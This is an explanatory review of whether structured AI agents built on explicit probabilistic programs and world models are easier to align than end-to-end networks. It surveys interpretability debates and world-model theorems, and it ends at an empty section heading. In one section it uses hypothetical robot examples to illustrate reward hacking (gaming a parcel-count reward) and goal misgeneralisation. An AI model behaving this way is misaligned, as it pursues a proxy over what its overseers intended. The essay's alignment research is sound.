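# Would AI Built on Explicit Probabilistic Programs and World Models Be Easier to Align?

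## Two ways to build an agent and four tests of alignment

An AI agent takes in observations and chooses actions. Aligning it means getting it to act as the people responsible for it want, including in situations nobody prepared it for. Agent designs range from structured agents to end-to-end networks. A structured agent keeps its beliefs in a model with separate, named parts, updates them by the rules of probability, and searches for the action whose predicted result scores best on a stated goal. An end-to-end network learns perception, prediction and choice of action together, in one large set of numerical weights.

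Some researchers expect structured agents to be easier to align because a person could look up an agent's beliefs and goals. ProbComp (2026) is a project to scale up this style of AI as an alternative to ever larger neural networks. Its developers hope to build programs that can "report what they know, what they don't, and why", and that engineers can design, debug and test in modules.

Both designs can contain a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. For questions of alignment, it is enough to define a world model as the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including what the system's own actions would cause. The model is explicit if it consists of separate variables, rules or code that a person can inspect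 and edit piece by piece.

### A delivery robot at a door

Suppose a robot can reach its customer through a door or by a longer detour. Its model starts with a probability of 0.2, called the prior, that the door is locked. The robot's sensor reports "locked" 90% of the time when the door is locked and 10% of the time when it is open. The sensor now reports "locked".

The sensor could give that reading in two ways. Either the door is locked and the sensor is right, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or the door is open and the sensor is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The first case makes up 0.18 of the total 0.26, so the probability that the door is locked rises from the prior of 0.2 to 0.69. This probability, updated on the evidence, is called the posterior, and it is calculated with Bayes' rule.

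The planner then searches for actions whose predicted results score well under a utility function. Here that function has only three entries: the door route scores 10 if the door is open and −5 if it is locked, and the detour scores 4 either way. Trying the door therefore has an expected score of 0.31 × 10 − 0.69 × 5, or about −0.4, so the robot takes the detour. Before the reading, the door's expected score was 7, and the robot would have tried it. The choice flips when the probability of a locked door passes 0.4.

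The model of door and sensor is a probabilistic program, meaning a program that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution, which can be conditioned on observations. Staton's *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* explains conditioning with a quick opinion poll of a hundred people that splits 51 to 49. To estimate the leader's chance of winning, the program draws a true vote share at random and then simulates a hundred votes. It is run millions of times, and the runs that don't reproduce the poll are discarded. The leader wins in 58% of the rest. The same crude method works on the door. Of a thousand runs, about 200 have a locked door, and 180 of those give a "locked" reading. The other 800 have an open door, and 80 of those also give a "locked" reading. That leaves 260 runs, 180 of them with a locked door, which is 0.69 again. Practical systems use faster algorithms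 to approximate the same answer.

Every number in this story sits where a person can find it. Each edit below starts from the original figures and changes one thing.

| Part | What a person can look up | A possible edit and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 that the door is locked | Set it to 0.05, for a building that rarely locks up: the posterior drops to 0.32 and the robot tries the door |
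| Sensor model | 90% hits, 10% false alarms | Raise false alarms to 40%: the posterior drops to 0.36 and the robot tries the door |
| Posterior | 0.69 after the reading | Overwrite it with 0 after a call to the caretaker: the door is now worth 10 |
| Utility function | 10, −5 and 4 | Cut the detour to −1, because it crosses a busy road: the door wins at −0.4 |
| Planner | Door −0.4, detour 4 | Add a free second reading to the list of actions: looking again is worth about 5.0, so the robot looks again |

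The last row assumes that the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next, which real sensors often violate.

The door stays as it is while the robot looks at it, and that keeps the sums short. For a world that changes and that the agent sees only in part, the standard formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, write the general update in one line:

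Q′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) Q(s)

Q is the old belief over states s, T is the probability that action a turns state s into s′, and O is the probability of observation o in state s′. The agent uses its model to predict the probability of each next state, multiplies it by the probability of the actual observation in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

A fuller structured agent is unsure which program describes its world, as well as whether the door is locked. It spreads its prior over many candidate programs, usually with more weight on short ones. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 95% to the program above and 5% to a rival in which the sensor is broken and always reports "locked". The sensor then reports "locked" at five different doors in a row. The probability of that run is 0.26 to the fifth power, or about one in 840, under the first program and 1 under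 the rival. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the broken-sensor program rises from 5% to 98%. Learning by searching for programs that explain the data is called program induction.

If the designers had left dead sensors off the list, all the arithmetic would still have been correct, but the robot would have made five unnecessary detours. No hypothesis it could consider would have matched reality, a condition known as model misspecification. A related problem concerns the ontology, the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. This robot's ontology describes doors only as locked or open, so no setting of the probabilities can represent an open door with a dog asleep behind it.

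A reward signal and a safety specification are both easy to confuse with the utility function. A reward signal is a number that the agent receives during training or operation, such as one point whenever the customer's doorbell camera registers a parcel. The reward may not match what the designers want. A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects on the modelled world are acceptable. For example, it might require the chance of running into a locked door to stay below 0.05. Under this rule, the robot could not try the door before any reading, even though the door is then worth 7, but it could after an "open" reading, which lowers the chance to 0.03. In the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, which Staton reproduces, a third component called a verifier calculates how far a system meets such a specification.

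### The same robot as one network

*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, defines an end-to-end vision-language-action model as one that directly maps visual input and human instructions to low-level actions. One well-known example, RT-2, adds robot control to a model already trained on web images and text. It represents actions as tokens, the same units it uses for words. Older robots mostly ran on pipelines in which engineers built object detection, planning and motor control separately. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an account of experiments with a UR5 robot arm, the end-to-end design should transfer knowledge between tasks and robots, but one drawback is that its decision process is less transparent.

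Such a network, placed in front of the door, may behave exactly as the structured robot does. Its activations may even contain a quantity that tracks the 0.69. But nobody labelled that quantity, and there is no line of code to change when the building alters its locking hours. The usual remedy is more training. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) says that the competence of these models "cannot be edited, audited, or recombined after training". That is too strong as a general claim, since further training does edit behaviour and how far researchers can learn to read the weights is still an open question, but it is a fair description of the robot owner's situation.

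Actual products don't fit the definition exactly. Google DeepMind (2026) offers a vision-language-action model for humanoid robots and a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans tasks lasting several minutes. The second model is also a neural network, so this split separates planning from movement without adding an explicit model.

Discussions of trained systems often raise two kinds of failure, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a robot that earns a point per registered parcel might learn to carry one parcel past the doorbell camera twice. A planner in a structured agent will exploit a badly written utility function just as readily. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. If every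 customer in the training buildings lived behind a blue door, the network may have learned to head for blue doors, and in a new building it would then competently deliver the parcel to the wrong flat.

### Learning to write as program induction

The best-known demonstration that a machine can learn explicit programs from raw data is *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015). Its learner can recognise an unfamiliar handwritten letter after seeing a single picture of it, and can draw new examples that most human judges could not tell from a person's.

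Each letter, for this learner, is a small program for drawing it. The program fixes how many pen strokes there are and how many sub-strokes each contains. It picks the sub-strokes from a library of primitive movements, with each choice shifting the odds for the next, and gives each one a shape and size as a curve. Then it places every stroke relative to the earlier ones: independently, at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, or somewhere along it. All this describes the letter as a type. Running the program produces one written token. The run adds the jitter of a hand, draws an exact starting point for each stroke, stretches or slants the whole figure, and lays ink on a grid where each pixel turns black with some probability. Writing ψ for the type, θ for a token and I for its image, the probability of a letter together with M pictures of it is

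P(ψ) × Π P(θₘ | ψ) P(Iₘ | θₘ), with the product running over m = 1 to M.

To learn, the system has to work backwards from an image to the programs that could have drawn it. There are far too many to check, so fast methods propose ways to split the image into strokes, and local search refines the best ones. A short list of scored programs then approximates the full posterior. The system learned its prior from characters in 30 alphabets and recordings of how people moved the pen to draw them.

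In the main test, the learner saw one new character and had to find the same character among twenty written by someone else. It erred 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people. The best neural network in the comparison, which was optimised for this task, erred 8.0% of the time, and a standard convolutional network 13.5%. After training on only five alphabets, the program learner's error stayed near 4%, while the convolutional network's rose above 22%. When Lake and colleagues limited the learner to letters made of a single stroke, so that it could no longer compose parts, its error rose to 14.0%.

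The learner represents a letter in parts that people can name. For example, one can point at the second stroke and see that the system represents it as starting halfway down the first. But the researchers had built in the idea that letters consist of pen strokes, so the learner never had to find its own ontology, and it did not represent symmetry or parallel lines. The researchers compared it with the neural networks of 2015. It is also not an agent, because it has a prior, programs and a posterior, but no planner or utility function.

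### Four things that go by the name of world model

People write some world models by hand, such as the delivery robot's or a physics engine. Staton shows a fragment in Scenic, a language for driving scenarios, in which a simulated car brakes once a pedestrian comes closer than a randomly drawn threshold. Anyone who reads code can see what this fragment does. But a person has to write the model for each new environment, as Bai (2026) points out in *VisualPatchWorld*.

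Other explicit models come from program search, as the handwriting programs did. *PatchWorld* (2026) searches for a Python program that replays an agent's logged experience, and a person can then patch one rule or belief in that program without changing the rest. Bai's own system first runs short experiments to pick the right form of law from a small family, such as whether a pushed block keeps its momentum or stops when the pushing stops. Only then does it fit the constants, because no choice of constants can make the wrong form fit. On a reaching task with a simulated arm, it succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 8% for earlier code-based methods.

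A third source, and recently the most active, is a language model that writes the world model as code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a language model that predicts the next state itself, and so is the world model, from one that only writes the program that makes the predictions. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write four short probabilistic programs, for the starting state, the effects of actions, the sensor and the reward. In its running example, which resembles the delivery robot's problem, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure, and listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. The language model is given ten human demonstrations, its programs are tested against the recorded data, and it repairs any that rule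 out something that happened. On a real four-legged robot searching for an apple, the learned starting-state program reflected the fact that the apple was always on one kind of furniture.

That test checks only whether a program gives the recorded events a probability above zero. This is a known weakness, because a program that allows nearly anything to happen scores very well. Six and colleagues instead score programs by how probable they make the observations, and they don't use the hidden states that Curtis and colleagues reveal to the learner after each episode. But in both projects, people supplied the ontology as a list of named fields, such as the agent's position and the object it carries.

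Neural world models are the fourth kind, and they are not explicit. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that most successful world models predict in a learned latent space, where a vector of numbers represents the state of the world. LeWorldModel, which *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) takes as its starting point, learns from pixels and plans by ranking action sequences by how close the predicted final vector is to a goal vector. It has a separate predictor, planner and goal, and in that respect it is closer to the structured agent than to an end-to-end network. But no entry in its state vector means "door locked". Making the numbers discrete doesn't by itself give them such meanings. DreamerV2, which plays Atari games, represents its world with 32 variables of 32 possible values each, and no designer gave any of those values a meaning. Bai observes that when such a model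 predicts wrongly, there is "no editable equation" to repair.

A system's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. Meta's Code World Model, the subject of *CWM* (2025), is purely a neural network, a language model with 32 billion parameters that learned to predict what running code does. *Code World Model* (2026) describes an unrelated hybrid in which a program written by a coding agent keeps an explicit record of a scene's state and a learned video model draws the pictures.

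Some code chooses actions rather than predicting anything, including the programs that run many of the robots Jena and colleagues survey. One such program could be "If the sensor reads locked, take the detour." This rule is easy to read, and with the original payoffs it matches the planner's choice. If the detour's payoff drops to −1, the planner switches to the door, but the rule still sends the robot across the busy road. Code that does predict may leave out chance. *CASSANDRA* (2026) finds that existing code world models concentrate on deterministic settings, and adds a separate probabilistic model for everything else.

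### What "easier to align" would have to mean

The claim that explicit systems are easier to align combines several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another, so we use four tests to separate them.

One test is whether designers can state the goal so that a system pursuing the written version does what they meant. The robot's three payoffs looked complete until the detour turned out to cross a busy road. Factors outside the utility function can also steer a planner. The planner of Curtis and colleagues also penalizes plans for relying on improbable observations and for leaving the agent uncertain, and two more numbers set how much those penalties count. Someone who read only the reward program would miss both the penalties and their weights.

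Another test is whether a person can read the system, which means finding out what it believes, tracing why it chose an action, spotting a fault, and foreseeing what an edit will do. A person can do all of this with the five-row table above. People disagree about whether anyone could do it with a model big enough to be useful.

Another test is whether the system can infer what people want, since nobody will write all of it down. Inverse planning infers someone's goal by finding which goal would make their observed actions sensible. Suppose a human courier sees the same "locked" reading and walks up to the door anyway. That makes no sense given the robot's beliefs and payoffs, but the courier may loathe the detour or have a key. A system with an explicit planner can run the planner under each explanation and compare the predicted behaviour with what the courier did. The comparison may not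 identify the courier's goal, though, because an odd goal and a different belief can produce the same walk.

The last test is whether the agent behaves acceptably in unfamiliar situations, even if it doesn't complete its task. A robot in a strange building may wait, ask for help or take a longer route, as long as it does nothing its owners would object to. Structured agents can fail this test through misspecification, and trained networks through goal misgeneralisation. An agent that passes one test can still fail another. For example, the robot with the dead sensor is perfectly readable but still makes its five pointless detours.

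All four tests also require the system to be capable enough for someone to use it. The programs in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reproduce small worlds exactly, but the 7-billion-parameter language model that writes each one in a single piece fails once a world has more than about eight interacting rules. Bai's programs push a block to its target in 22% of attempts, against 96% for LeWorldModel, even though the programs learn from ready-made descriptions of the objects and LeWorldModel learns from pixels. The programs do better at moving a cube with a gripper, succeeding in 86% of attempts against 74% for LeWorldModel.

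## The argument over whether people could read a learned world model

The delivery robot's table has five rows, each with an English name. People who call explicit models readable often picture a model of about that size. A useful world model would need to cover far more than one door, and a machine would have to learn most of it from data. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could still read the result, and a well-known argument for doubting it starts with the names.

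### The robot with its names removed

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) disputes the common view that models built from logic, probability or causal diagrams are easy to interpret while neural networks are not. His example is a causal network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics never uses these words, however clear they make the diagram look. The same diagram and code could equally describe a person whose room temperature and exercise both vary with the season and both affect sleep, which affects the next day's work.

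The delivery robot's model can go through the same treatment, with a random string in place of each name.

| With names | With random strings |
|---|---|
| door_locked has probability 0.2 | kq7 has probability 0.2 |
| If door_locked, reads_locked has probability 0.9 | If kq7, wv2 has probability 0.9 |
| If not door_locked, reads_locked has probability 0.1 | If not kq7, wv2 has probability 0.1 |
| try_door scores −5 if door_locked, otherwise 10 | zt4 scores −5 if kq7, otherwise 10 |
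| take_detour scores 4 | mb9 scores 4 |

The robot behaves exactly as before, choosing mb9 after a reading of wv2. The same five lines could run a plumber's robot, with kq7 standing for a blocked pipe and wv2 for a pressure gauge reading.

Wentworth takes interpreting a system to mean connecting its internal variables to things in the world. Researchers who study neural networks do this when they look for a neuron that reliably responds to trees. Doing it for a causal network would mean ignoring a node's label, which has no effect on the calculation, and working out what the node actually tracks. Wentworth argues that this is basically the same problem, and that nobody can solve it any better for a causal network than for a neural one. He even suggests that the neural network has an advantage, because its nodes are unlabelled and so nobody assumes they already know what the nodes mean.

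A wrongly named variable can do damage. Suppose the robot's sensor responds to a dark hallway, and the caretaker usually turns off the lights when locking up. A variable called door_locked would then track whether the lights were off. It would look correct in nearly every check until somebody installed a night light. The robot would then treat locked doors as unlocked and walk into them.

A reader of the renamed table can still see that the robot chose mb9 because the probability of kq7 was above 0.4, and can predict that raising the third number to 0.4 would make the robot choose zt4. But the reader can't tell whether 0.2 is a sensible figure, or whether anyone should mind the robot choosing zt4. So Wentworth's argument applies to finding out what a system believes and spotting its mistakes about the world, and much less to tracing a decision or predicting the effect of an edit.

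Some of the disagreement under the post came from people using "interpretability" for these different abilities. One commenter described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads its code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter, and the commenter counted that as interpretability. Wentworth replied that he would call the detector uninterpretable, because anyone who took its output to mean "tree" would be wrong. They agreed about what the detector does. Knowing in advance where a part will fail is very useful to a safety inspector, even if the part has a misleading name.

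Other commenters pointed out that engineers don't pick variable names at random. The season can come from a calendar and the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve, so the designers fix what each variable means when they connect it. That is a good answer for a hand-built model. Wentworth responded that nobody could hand-build a model that does what deep learning does, so the fair comparison is with an explicit model whose structure a machine generated. He added that variables drift from their supposed meanings even in programs that people wrote, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind.

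### Readable structure and readable names

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, accepted that learned programs often have uninformative variable names, but treated the readability of their structure as a separate question. In most existing systems, the learner searches a space of programs that people designed using parts meaningful to them. The handwriting learner built by Lake and colleagues could propose only strokes and ways of joining them. Similarly, a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues explains data that change over time using a grammar of parts such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change, so a person can ask how probable it is that a given series has a cycle.

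Tan also expected the naming problem to shrink, because researchers were starting to use natural language to guide the search for programs and language models to restore sensible names to deliberately scrambled code. The programs that language models now write, like those of Curtis and colleagues, have readable names, which makes them quicker to read but doesn't fully answer Wentworth. A name chosen by a language model is a guess about what the variable tracks. The check that Curtis and colleagues ran tests only whether a program allows the recorded events, so it would pass a door_locked variable that actually tracked the lights.

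The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also doubted that the structure would stay readable. He accepted that a model of handwriting can have a clear structure, but he thought that scaling the method up to the whole world might make the model a billion times more complicated. It would have entries for the usual colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day and the kinds of problem that call for a particular inequality. He asked how anyone would attach English names to the intuitions that a great physicist uses while thinking about mathematics.

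Tan answered by pointing to large symbolic models that already exist. The Unity game engine models the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and the GLEAMviz simulator models the global spread of epidemics. No single person understands every part of such a system, yet people can build, repair and improve it. Byrnes agreed that readable models can be useful, but he thought they would be too simple to suffice for artificial general intelligence. He wanted to discuss the possibility that, by that stage, nobody could read either kind of model.

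Tan's examples show that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable, since a team can divide up the reading. But people wrote those simulators over many years, choosing each part because they understood what it would do. Each simulator also covers one subject that scientists had already worked out. Tan acknowledged that program synthesis had only begun to reproduce people's skill at writing such programs, so the examples don't show that a learning system would find a large readable model.

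### Fixed algorithms and parts with a stated job

Another reply to Wentworth is that people would at least know how an explicit system uses its model, because it applies a known inference algorithm, such as Bayes' rule or an approximation to it. One commenter argued that if researchers took apart a neural network and found it running a particular algorithm for Bayesian inference on a huge causal network, that would be enormous progress, even if the causal network remained a mess. Anyone who builds the explicit system, the commenter argued, has this knowledge from the start. The algorithm also limits what the system can compute, which leaves fewer places where a dangerous computation could go unnoticed.

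The delivery robot's posterior can therefore come only from the prior and the sensor model, so nobody needs to search the update rule for a hidden preference about blue doors. An end-to-end network provides no such assurance, because any of its weights could affect any of its decisions.

This assurance is limited if the learner can choose any program as its model, because the fixed algorithm will run whatever that program contains. One participant in the discussion made the related point that a causal network without its inference algorithm is a circuit much like a neural network, and that both restrict which parts can influence which others. The argument is therefore strongest for systems with a narrow modelling language, but such a language is also more likely to be unable to describe something important.

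Another commenter focused on how designers improve the parts. Designers can build and test each part for a job that people have defined, and argue for why the parts fit together. Or they can optimise all the parts end to end, but then nothing keeps any part doing a recognisable job. If a network's internal state only has to help it predict rewards, it need not record anything a person would call the state of the world.

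This commenter thought such differences would let people build more capable systems before running into catastrophic misalignment, possibly with a large loss of performance. Engineers could regain some speed by training a fast network to imitate a slow explicit planner, but that would bring back some of the original problem. The commenter also thought that a system that learns its probabilistic model from data differs mostly in degree from a neural network, and wasn't sure that the difference was large or important.

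A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can lose its readability advantage over a neural network as it grows. A program synthesis researcher in the discussion cited work that approximates neural networks with decision trees and asked whether anyone would deny that the tree is more readable. Nobody would deny it for a small tree, but someone asked about a tree that approximated GPT-3. A person could trace any one of that tree's decisions back through its branches but would still struggle to predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. The researcher answered that being able to trace a decision is an advantage over neural networks, and that the same complaint applies to any large piece of software. A small neural network may be easier to work through by hand than a decision tree with a million branches.

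### M and N unlabelled parameters

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes argued that interpretability depends on how large the models are. Suppose solving a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled parameters with deep learning and 5 with probabilistic programming. The probabilistic program is then clearly easier to interpret, and Wentworth's title is wrong. If the numbers are instead a quadrillion and a trillion, the probabilistic program may still be easier in some literal sense, but nobody can read either one. Byrnes proposed a more defensible title, roughly that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

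Mayer (2024), in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, proposed that people design the algorithms of intelligence directly, instead of growing a system by training, so that they can reason about the result. Byrnes replied with a more concrete version of his argument, saying that it is hopelessly impractical for programmers to type in facts like "tires are black", so a learning algorithm would have to find them in unlabelled data. The result would be a giant data structure in which, for example, entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483 with probability 0.36, and the AI's goals would have to refer to entities like these.

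Mayer objected that structure can still help a lot. For example, a neural network trained to do modular arithmetic, the kind used to add hours on a clock, may use a roundabout method based on Fourier transforms, while the obvious Python version is far easier to follow. Byrnes thought this example was unrepresentative because the Python version has no unlabelled parameters. As a realistic comparison, he suggested two image classifiers, one a network with 100 million weights and the other 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He thought the code would be only slightly less inscrutable.

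Rough arithmetic suggests that the smaller version of his example is less discouraging than the larger one. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read the 5 million lines in 25,000 hours, or about twelve and a half working years, and a team of ten could do it in fifteen months. If finding out what each name tracked took ten minutes of experiments, the million names would take more than 80 working years. A company that badly wanted to know could pay for that. But reading a trillion entries at one per second without a break would take about 32,000 years. These rates are generous guesses, and understanding how the parts interact would take much longer than reading them. Still, they suggest that over a wide range of values for M, its size could determine whether people could read the model.

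M may also not be much smaller than N. Another commenter on Wentworth's post expected flexible probabilistic programs to need roughly as many parameters as neural networks. On this view, the programs need far fewer only if people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn.

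In August 2025 Byrnes returned to the subject, prompted by an old complaint by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers. Byrnes asked what the alternative was. He argued that a simple, readable learning algorithm wouldn't be enough, because GPT-3 already had one. Shrinking the model from 175 billion numbers to 175,000 might make it readable, but he didn't believe so few numbers could hold what people know, since the average adult knows 20,000 words. He also argued that a causal diagram with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would be no more useful than the matrices.

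One answer he received offered a more modest hope, that people might never read all the content but might have a learning algorithm that stores every concept in a known format and uses it in a known way, even if there were a billion concepts. Mayer had hoped for something similar. He accepted that a world model is by default too large to read, and wanted to constrain the code that builds it. Programmers already constrain their code when they avoid "goto", a command that lets a program jump to any other line. Code without it is easier to follow, whatever the code is about. Mayer said he didn't yet know which properties of a world model would help in this way.

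Byrnes doubted that any storage format would be enough. Alignment depends on distinctions like that between advising and manipulating a person, and he saw no reason why storing knowledge as a graph or as weights would make that distinction easier to find. He also thought that large language models might have safety advantages because they rely on human concepts and reason in written text. If so, an explicit system could have a more readable world model than a language model and still be harder to oversee.

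### Whether matrices are the most readable option

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, went further than Byrnes and suggested that matrices may be the most readable known route to general intelligence. Evolution produced intelligence by connecting huge numbers of simple units, and neural networks have outperformed decades of attempts to engineer it another way. If intelligence does need such networks, the realistic alternatives to matrices are harder to read. In a brain, the timing of individual pulses matters and the cells don't work in step. In an analog device, just reading the strength of one connection could be a major task. A digital network computes in orderly steps, and anyone with the file can copy it, stop it and look at every number.

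1a3orn also noted that researchers had already found neurons that respond to ideas as abstract as Catholicism, altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving network by changing a single activation. 1a3orn blamed the subject matter for the parts of large models that nobody had explained. Human text covers everything that exists, might exist or couldn't exist, so any model that predicted it as well as GPT-4 did would have to represent all of that and would be hard to understand at first, whatever its format.

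This last claim is a prediction, and there was no explicit model of comparable ability to test it on. The comparison with brains and analog devices also leaves out programs, which are what supporters of explicit models propose. The case against programs rests on the historical record, which 1a3orn acknowledged is not proof. That record is fair evidence that purely hand-built systems won't reach comparable ability, but weaker evidence against programs that neural networks write, a method that had barely begun in 2023.

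The main counter-argument, made in reply to Byrnes's 2025 question, comes from computer security. People who need a complicated artefact to be secure generally restrict how they build it from the start, rather than building it by any method that works and trying to secure it afterwards. A programmer can easily write code that is sure to finish running by using only loops with a fixed number of repetitions. But it may be impossible in practice to find out whether an arbitrary program from the internet ever stops. Even very simple rules can be too hard to analyse. The Collatz rule halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Mathematicians have tried for decades without success to prove that repeating this rule eventually takes every starting number to 1.

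Byrnes found this helpful, and it explains why someone might prefer an explicit system even without being able to read all of it. An engineer who knows that a program contains no unbounded loops knows something useful about every line, including those nobody has read. But it is hard to choose restrictions that matter for alignment. Whether a program always finishes is a property of the code alone, while whether it ever manipulates a customer depends on what the code's variables refer to in the world, which is Wentworth's problem again.

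### Legg's theorem on predictors

Some people in this debate cite a theorem as proof that good world models have to be complicated. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Shane Legg, 2006) considers predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor in the same way.

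For any predictor, his proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each prediction. For example, one simple predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat. The sequence therefore begins with 1, the predictor predicts another 1, and the next digit is 0. Continuing this way produces 101010 without end. The program that generates the sequence contains only the predictor and a short instruction to do the opposite, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

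It follows that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. In symbols, write K for complexity and suppose that a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The contrary sequence built from p must then have a complexity above n, since p can't learn it, and so

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. Legg assumed unlimited data and computing time, so neither can rescue a simple predictor.

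A simple system can predict some complex sequences, although people sometimes shorten this result to the claim that a predictor must be as complex as whatever it predicts. The same paper gives a counterexample: a random string of a million digits followed by endless zeros is very complex, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn it. The theorem applies to a predictor that must handle every sequence up to a certain complexity, including those built to defeat it, whereas a delivery robot only has to handle the environment it works in.

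Complexity in this sense is also different from being hard to read. Legg describes a predictor close to the theoretical minimum length. It runs all programs of length up to n side by side and follows one that matches the data so far. This method takes a few sentences to explain, but almost all of the predictor's length is one enormous number, the count of those programs that keep producing output forever. No general method can compute that count. An inspector would fully understand the method but learn nothing from looking at the number.

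Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, applied the theorem to the hope of writing one beautiful, well-commented algorithm for intelligence. The algorithm that trains a language model is fairly simple, but the trained model that people use is highly complicated, and it can itself learn new patterns from the text it is given. Wyeth expected any short algorithm for intelligence to become similarly complicated as it learned and modified itself.

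Wyeth also argued from compression. A file that is as short as possible has no remaining pattern, so it looks like random noise to anyone without the right machine to run it. If understanding the world means compressing it, then a system that understands the world deeply will look like noise from outside. This should worry people who work on program induction, because their methods usually prefer short programs, and the shortest program for a job is rarely the clearest. But they could let a learner accept a longer, clearer program that repeats itself and keeps its parts separate, as human programmers do all the time. Wyeth called his essay intuitive speculation, and he still thought that a deeper understanding of intelligence would probably lead to safer algorithms, since people could choose more wisely what the system optimises.

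### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Explicit systems lose some of their advantage if networks also contain world models that people can extract. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem in *General agents contain world models* that seems to imply that they do. Their method infers the world model from behaviour and known goals, whereas inverse planning infers goals from behaviour and a world model.

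The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose the door is locked on 20% of tries, independently each time. An experimenter gives the robot a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can press a left button and then find the door locked on at most k of its next 20 tries, or press a right button and then find it locked on more than k. With k at 3, the left option succeeds 41% of the time and the right option 59%, so a competent robot presses right. With k at 4, the left option succeeds 63% of the time, so it presses left. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door is locked on roughly 15 to 20% of tries, without inspecting the robot's internals or asking it about doors.

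The general result covers any agent that achieves goals with up to n steps at a rate of at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.2, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. This limit shrinks as the agent becomes able to handle longer goals, so an agent can't be good at long tasks of this kind without its behaviour encoding an accurate model. For rare events, though, the error can be large relative to the true probability. With the same n and δ, the estimate for an event with a true probability of 0.001 could be nearly six times the true value, and many of the accidents that people worry about are rare.

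Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. They proved an exception for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such agents need no world model, and their behaviour may reveal nothing about the odds of different outcomes.

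The theorem shows less about readability than the paper's title might suggest. The experimenter has to supply the list of states used to define the goals, so the method assumes Wentworth's problem has already been solved. It produces a table of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The test world needed 2,000 entries. A world with only thirty independent yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and with five actions its table would have more than five billion billion entries. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but don't show that the agent uses it to plan.

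The basic method is also limited as a way to audit an agent's beliefs, because it recovers how the world really works, while an auditor would most like to find the beliefs that are wrong. A variant from the same researchers recovers the agent's own model, but it assumes that the agent has one and acts almost consistently with it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the full state of the world. The random agents have to reach more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent that always tossed a coin between the two buttons could reach half of it while revealing nothing. The extension to limited sight holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because in the proof the agent can wander at random after its first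 move, so it needs only the right odds for choosing a button. Cifuentes notes that the result depends on writing the goals in terms of the real states. If the goals mention only what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world. The same could be true of a robot trained to produce the right camera images.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its world model where the agent is incompetent. For goals that the agent handles badly, one can construct a different model that fits the same behaviour. General agents are typically near their best only at certain critical steps, so an observer can expect guarantees for only parts of the world model. This fits with the experiment by Richens and colleagues, in which the average error was low but the error on any particular transition could still have been high.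 *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) raises another difficulty. In the earlier proofs, the agent being queried receives its task as an explicit input, whereas an agent that has to work out its situation from experience must hold any knowledge of the world in its memory.

### How large the difference is

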